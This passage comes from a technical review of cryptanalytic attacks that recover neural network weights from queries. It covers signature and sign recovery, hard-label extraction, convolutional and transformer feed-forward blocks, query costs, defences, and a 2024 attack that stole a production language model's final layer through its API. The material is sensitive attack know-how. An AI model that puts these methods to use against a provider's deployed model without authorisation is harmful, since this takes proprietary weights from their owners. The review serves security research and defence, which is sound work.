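| 3072-8⁽⁸⁾-10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.90% | 73% | about 930 million | 19.5 hours |
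| 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 | MNIST | 99.68% | 75% | about 300 million | 1.8 hours |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | MNIST | stopped at layer 7 | – | – | – |

(The paper's introduction gives the first network one output, but its results list ten, one for each class.)

An effective weight is one that can affect the output somewhere in the region the attacker searches. Coverage is the share of inputs whose output depends only on recovered weights. The share of effective weights recovered is much higher than coverage because the first hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network is the easiest to recover and holds 24,576 of the network's 25,104 weights. An attacker who recovered only that layer would have about 98% of the weights but a useless copy. From the third hidden layer on, the attack recovered between 90% and 95% of each layer's effective weights, and a single missing weight in layer 4 affected the output for 23% of all inputs.

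On roughly the covered share of inputs, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's. The inputs were random points in a box from −1,000 to 1,000 in every coordinate. Ordinary images fill only a tiny part of this box, so coverage on images could be quite different.

The extraction took about 37,000 queries per weight, whereas Carlini and colleagues had needed about 30 per weight for their largest network, which had a single hidden layer. More queries do not always help. Some neurons switch only at inputs where a particular neuron in the previous layer is inactive. The weight between the two then cannot be detected at any of the switching neuron's critical points, even if both neurons are active elsewhere and the weight affects the output there. In a test on the 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network with all preceding layers given, doubling the number of critical points raised the coverage only from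 74.1% to 74.8%.

These runs test signature recovery more than sign recovery, because a layer of eight neurons has only 256 sign patterns, few enough for the exhaustive search of 2020. The polynomial methods are indispensable in wider layers, such as the 64-neuron layers that Foerster and colleagues attacked in shallower networks. No experiment described here attacks an eight-layer network of that width from queries alone. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, September 2026) still cited the work of Liu and colleagues as the recent advance to deeper networks.

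### Rounding errors

The run on the 16-neuron network stopped at layer 7, where the attack found only 12 of the 16 signatures, too imprecisely to determine any signs. When given the true parameters of the earlier layers, the same method had recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every deeper layer. The run therefore failed because of error accumulated from earlier layers, and Liu and colleagues name floating-point imprecision as the main remaining limit on end-to-end extraction.

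The refinement step of Carlini and colleagues can be slow. Foerster and colleagues found that it took up to 33 times as long as signature recovery, and suggested skipping it or running it while the attack on the next layer begins. Sign recovery still worked well at the lower precision. However, each layer's signatures were about ten times less accurate when the previous layer had not been refined, and this error accumulates over eight layers.

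Liu and colleagues reused critical points they had already collected, so the step took little extra work, and they removed two other sources of error. One was the arbitrary scale of each recovered neuron. In one layer these scales ranged from 0.56 to 161.71, which amplified rounding errors when the attacker solved for the next layer's weights. Rescaling them to a common size made the partial signatures about ten times more precise. The other was critical points where the output's slope barely changes. A small error in the measured slopes greatly shifts the estimated location of such a point, so the team left these points out of the refinement.

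Abad and colleagues studied extraction at the lower precision many practical networks use, and improved it by using all the network's outputs. When one neuron switches, the slopes of every output change in proportion to the same signature. A network with ten outputs therefore gives ten noisy measurements of one direction from one set of queries, and a singular value decomposition finds the direction that fits them best. This recovered weights more accurately than using a single output, especially in 32-bit arithmetic. At lower precision it is harder to tell whether two nearby inputs lie in the same linear region, and two further refinements that depend on this can make the estimate worse.

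### Extraction with help

Another way past these obstacles is to give the attacker information that queries would not provide. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, October 2026) does this and lists each kind of help. The attack is intended for someone who sees only the predicted class, but the program also reads gradients, the values of hidden neurons and some of the true weights.

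They compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. Leaky ReLU blocks nothing, so applying it does not lower the rank, which removes one cause of the shortage of equations. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. The advantage did not appear in every network and layer, and it may not come from the activation function alone, because the Leaky ReLU version of the program also compared candidate neurons with the true weights to decide which to accept.

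On a small ReLU network, hiding the gap between the class scores reduced the number of accepted neurons from 142 to 24 out of 256. Biswas and colleagues filled in the parts they had not recovered by training on the target's answers, but their copies of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

### What "polynomial time" means here

Canales-Martínez and colleagues measure the attack's polynomial running time by counting arithmetic operations, assuming that the network and the attacker both compute with exact real numbers and that each operation takes one unit of time. They expect the number of bits needed in practice to grow only polynomially too, but do not prove it. They also call the attack heuristic, like most attacks on ciphers, and accept that it can fail in unlucky cases. For instance, the attacker may find no critical point for a neuron that almost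 never switches. They argue that this does little harm, because such a neuron behaves almost linearly and the next layer can absorb it.

This claim is consistent with a well-known hardness result. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether some three-neuron network fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so there is probably no polynomial-time method that works for every such list. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that their attacker is unlikely to face this barrier because it chooses the inputs. This does not prove that choosing inputs always makes extraction easy.

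In fact it does not, as a simple construction shows. Pick a secret list s of n numbers, each either 1 or −1, and build a network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(½ − |x₁ − s₁| − … − |xₙ − sₙ|)

Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), the network needs only 2n neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. Its output is zero everywhere except very close to s. s is one of 2ⁿ possible lists, and the regions around them do not overlap, so a query that returns zero rules out at most one. With 100 inputs, even an attacker with unlimited computing power would need on the order of 10³⁰ queries to find s.

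Therefore, no method can guarantee an exact copy of every ReLU network with a polynomial number of queries. The network in this construction is easy to copy approximately, however, because a function that always returns zero is wrong only in a tiny region. Nobody would train such a network for a useful task, and the construction does not show that the networks people do train are hard to extract.

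## Which networks and interfaces can be attacked, and what this means for model weights

Researchers have since removed most of the 2024 attack's conditions (a fully connected ReLU network, a known architecture, unrestricted inputs and raw outputs), usually one at a time and on small networks. The condition on inputs has been the hardest to remove. Every attack on hidden layers described below requires the attacker to submit arbitrary numbers as inputs and change them in very small steps.

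### From scores to labels

Few public services return raw outputs. Many return probabilities, but these protect the weights very little, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is normally the difference between two raw scores, which is also piecewise linear. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, extracted small networks from only the highest few probabilities, and the number of probabilities returned made no significant difference.

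A hard label gives much less information, only one bit per query if there are two classes. The first hard-label attack, in 2024, took exponential time and worked on networks with at most four hidden neurons. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) used the shape of the decision boundary in place of the missing slopes. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores are equal and the label changes.

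The scores are linear and the boundary is flat until a neuron switches, which makes the boundary bend. A point on such a bend, called a dual point, is therefore a critical point that the attacker can find from labels alone. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels, bisects the line between them to reach the boundary, and follows the boundary in a straight line until it bends. The attacker then measures the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, on both sides of the bend. Each measurement involves stepping slightly along one coordinate and using bisection to find how far to move along another to return to the boundary. The two distances give the ratio of two entries of the normal.

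The normals differ because the neuron contributes on only one side. If the normal on the inactive side is u, the one on the active side is u + c·w, where w is the neuron's weights and c is an unknown factor. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights (1, 2, 3). At one dual point the normals are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 3), and at another they are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 3). The attacker doesn't know the normals' lengths, so they can't find the weights by subtracting one normal from the other. But the weights must be a combination of the two normals at each point. Combinations of the first pair have second and third entries in the ratio 2 to 3, and combinations of the second pair have first and third entries in the ratio 1 to 3, so the weights must be a multiple of (1, 2, 3).

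With thousands of inputs, a match also shows that two dual points share a neuron, because almost no vector would satisfy both conditions if the points belonged to different neurons. With only three inputs, such a vector would exist either way.

To find the sign, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions from the bend and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. On the active side, the target neuron adds to the changes reaching later layers, so later neurons tend to switch sooner. As with the Neuron Wiggle, the attacker takes a majority vote, here over 100 to 1,000 dual points.

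The attack was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers, three of 256 neurons and one of 64. On a 256-core machine, recovering the signatures took about 16 hours and recovering the signs took an estimated 8.5 hours. All 832 signs were correct. The abstract describes this as extracting nearly a million parameters. However, the test of each layer assumed perfect knowledge of the earlier layers, and the program read gradients from the model itself and skipped grouping dual points by neuron.

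Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, timed the original grouping procedure on a sample and estimated that grouping 100,000 dual points in the first layer of this network would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. Their replacement took 6.4 hours. For each dual point, it computes a vector close to the neuron's signature, and it compares points by multiplying these vectors.

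### Is the hard-label attack polynomial?

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) objected that the attack has to find an input at which each neuron switches between active and inactive. In trained networks, they found neurons that stayed active under a great many queries, and for some of these the number of queries needed to find a switch grew exponentially with depth. Neurons that are always inactive don't hinder the attack, but one that is always active passes a varying value to the next layer, and the attack cannot continue without accounting for it.

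Canales-Martínez and colleagues had argued that the next layer can absorb such a neuron. Ito and colleagues propose a remedy, cross-layer extraction, that does this explicitly. While the neuron is active, its ReLU changes nothing, so its value is a linear function of the previous layer's output. The attacker estimates its combined effect by finding where neurons in the next layer switch on or off. The copy is correct wherever the neuron stays active, which is nearly everywhere.

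The same team then carried out the first complete hard-label extraction of trained deep networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, dropped the walk along the boundary and found the signs from the normals they already had. Since only the active side's normal contains the neuron's weights, the signature tends to line up more closely with that normal, in one direction or the other. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, 50 dual points per neuron gave 506 of 510 signs correctly, compared with 337 for the walk. (This test supplied the signatures and earlier layers.)

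In the end-to-end runs the attacker had only the architecture and the labels:

| Network | Training data | Queries | Inputs given the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-16⁽⁴⁾-10 | MNIST | about 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| 784-16⁽⁴⁾-10 | Fashion-MNIST | about 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| 784-16⁽⁶⁾-10 | MNIST | about 106 billion | 99.95% |
| 784-16⁽⁶⁾-10 | Fashion-MNIST | about 106 billion | 99.74% |

The test inputs were random noise, so agreement on real images could differ. The attack left out neurons active on at most 1% of such inputs. None of the four networks contained an always-active neuron, so these runs don't settle the 2025 objection. The six-layer networks took about 7.5 million queries per weight, roughly 200 times as many as the deepest raw-output extractions.

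Results for wider networks are only partial. *Normal Alignment* uses the fact that the normal tends to be longer on the active side, and combines this with a hard-label version of SOE. It recovered all 512 signs of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, again with the signatures and earlier layers supplied. On the same network, votes from the boundary walk were correct only about 53% of the time in layers 3 to 7.

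### Unknown architecture

Shen and colleagues showed that an attacker who can see raw outputs can also work out the number of layers and their widths. The attacker guesses that the first hidden layer has one neuron, then two, and so on. If the guess is too large, the signatures recovered in the next layer end in zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist.

If the layers do not widen, the attacker can find a layer's width faster with the Freeze test. When the guessed width is right, the output stays constant on exactly one side of the neuron's boundary. If the guess is too small, the attacker fails to hold the missing neurons constant, and the output changes on both sides. The attacker recognises the last hidden layer by its output coefficients, which are the same everywhere.

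The largest network the researchers extracted this way was a 784-64-64-10 network trained on MNIST. Extracting it took 44 minutes and about 8 million queries with Freeze, and two and a half hours with the zeros. In three of the smaller runs that used the zeros, the researchers supplied the correct signs. None of the networks had more than three hidden layers, so the method is untested at the depths where signature recovery becomes difficult.

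### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes one value at each position. Each position can count as a neuron whose weights are zero outside its patch of the image. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore stated that their attack works for convolutional networks without modification.

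This leaves out pooling, which combines neighboring values into one. Average pooling is linear and causes no difficulty. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, which hides many critical points. If one neuron in a window is crossing zero while its neighbor has the value 3, the window returns 3 on both sides of the crossing, so the output does not bend. Max pooling also creates new bends at inputs where two values tie for the largest.

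Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, used these ties to recover the kernel. Both tied values come from the same kernel k, applied to two patches p and q, so a tie means k·p + b = k·q + b. The bias b cancels, which leaves the linear equation k·(p − q) = 0. Enough ties determine the kernel up to a constant factor. A single ReLU critical point that the pooling does not hide then gives the bias and the kernel's sign, because the other values in its window must be negative.

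A raw-output attack on a modern version of LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network from 1998, recovered both convolutional layers and 93% of the weights in the first fully connected layer with about 160 million queries. The hard-label attack of Chen and colleagues recovered the two convolutional layers in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. Those layers contain only 2,572 of the network's 61,706 parameters, because each layer applies the same kernels at every position.

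An attacker can often work out the kernel's size and spacing too, because the nonzero entries of a recovered signature show which patch the neuron covers. Liu and colleagues used such patterns to recover the architecture of every convolutional network they tested, from raw outputs or from labels.

### Smooth activations and transformers

The kinks in a ReLU network, where single neurons stand out, expose it more than the blocking of negative values does. Freeze does not work on PReLU, a variant of Leaky ReLU that learns its slope for negative values, and the wiggle is weaker, but the kinks remain. Chen and colleagues recovered the signs and slopes by comparing the network's linear behavior on the two sides of each kink.

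Most transformers, the networks behind language models, use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU. These functions have no kinks, and all neurons contribute to the curvature at once. According to *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026), Asselineau and colleagues extended model-stealing techniques to a broad class of nonlinear activations in 2026. Hasan and Vassilev attacked the feed-forward block, a two-layer network in every transformer layer.

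For any one output of such a block, the matrix of second derivatives is

H = Σⱼ aⱼ·φ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)·wⱼwⱼᵀ

Here φ is the activation function, wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias of hidden neuron j, and aⱼ is its weight in that output. Choosing a different output or input x changes the coefficients but not the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ. The attacker estimates several of these sums by changing the input in small steps, then searches for one set of directions that fits them all.

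Hasan and Vassilev used 8,193 queries to estimate 16 of these matrices in small image transformers. The cosine between recovered and true directions averaged 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. This is far less precise than the ReLU attacks, since a cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees. They then kept these directions, fitted the block's other parameters to further answers, and put the copied block back into the original model. The resulting model's predictions agreed with the original's on more than 92% of images.

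The attacker in this experiment can feed any vector directly into the block and read its exact output. An ordinary customer of a language model cannot do that, but a company that splits a model across several machines or modules might expose such an interface. The number of queries grows with the square of the block's input size, so a block with 4,096 inputs would need about 34 million.

Attacking a whole language model from its public interface is harder still. Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, so the attacker cannot change an input by a millionth or bisect the line between two inputs. Attention, the step that moves information between tokens, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Layer normalisation divides by a number that it recalculates for each input. Both bend the function everywhere, even if the feed-forward blocks use ReLU. (Batch normalisation, common in image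 networks, is harmless here because its numbers are fixed after training and simply merge into the weights.)

### Defences

The obvious countermeasure is to round the output. Rounding to six decimals would hide the tiny changes that a wiggle causes, but the attacker can adapt by changing the step size. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding and added noise greatly reduced recovery when the attacker kept the same step size. A better step size raised the average cosine back to 0.92 under rounding and 0.91 under noise. A second derivative divides by the square of the step, so a step ten times larger shrinks the effect of rounding a hundredfold. In a ReLU network the attacker has less freedom to enlarge the step, because a large step may cross other neurons' boundaries.

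Returning only labels is the strictest form of this defence, but it also withholds the scores from customers who need them. For the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, it increased the number of queries an attacker needed by a factor of only about 13, from 160 million to 2.1 billion.

Query limits are more effective against the attacks that need the most queries. At 1,000 queries per second, the 106 billion queries for a six-layer hard-label extraction would take over three years, and a provider would probably notice. Extracting the 784-64-64-10 network at the same rate would take little more than two hours. A limit low enough to prevent that would also affect many legitimate customers.

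Another approach, from *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025), is to add a training penalty that makes neurons in the same layer similar to each other, so that the attacker has trouble telling them apart. The penalty changed accuracy by less than 1% and adds no computation when the network is in use. Wu, Liu and colleagues broke the defence in 2026 with a better way of grouping critical points.

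### Other ways to take a model

Someone who wants the weights of a large model has easier options than cryptanalytic extraction. Copying the weight files yields every parameter exactly, whatever the architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways an attacker could obtain weights, including compromised credentials and bribed employees. Many people who want a model care only about what it can do, and they can train a new model on the target's answers. This requires only ordinary access, though it doesn't reveal the original weights.

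In one case, queries have revealed weights of commercial language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) targeted the final layer, which turns an internal vector of h numbers into a score for each of many thousands of tokens. Because this layer is linear, all score vectors lie in a space of h dimensions. An attacker who collects more than h of them can work out h and recover the layer up to an unknown invertible matrix. This cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack worked on text models because it needs no kinks or tiny input steps, but it does not extend to the layers below.

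The security expert Bruce Schneier called the 2024 sign-recovery result much more theoretical than practical. That is still a fair description for large language models, whose owners have more reason to worry about stolen files and imitation. The researchers behind the attacks stress that a black-box interface does not by itself keep weights secret, and Shen and colleagues add that hiding the architecture would not be a promising protection either. The experiments support these claims for small networks.

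The most exposed systems are small fully connected or shallow convolutional networks that accept arbitrary numbers and return precise scores. Chen and colleagues point out that shallow convolutional networks are still used in edge computing, low-power wearables and privacy-preserving inference. When an attacker has the wearable, no provider is monitoring the queries. In privacy-preserving inference, the customer may send encrypted inputs, which the provider cannot check for resemblance to real data.
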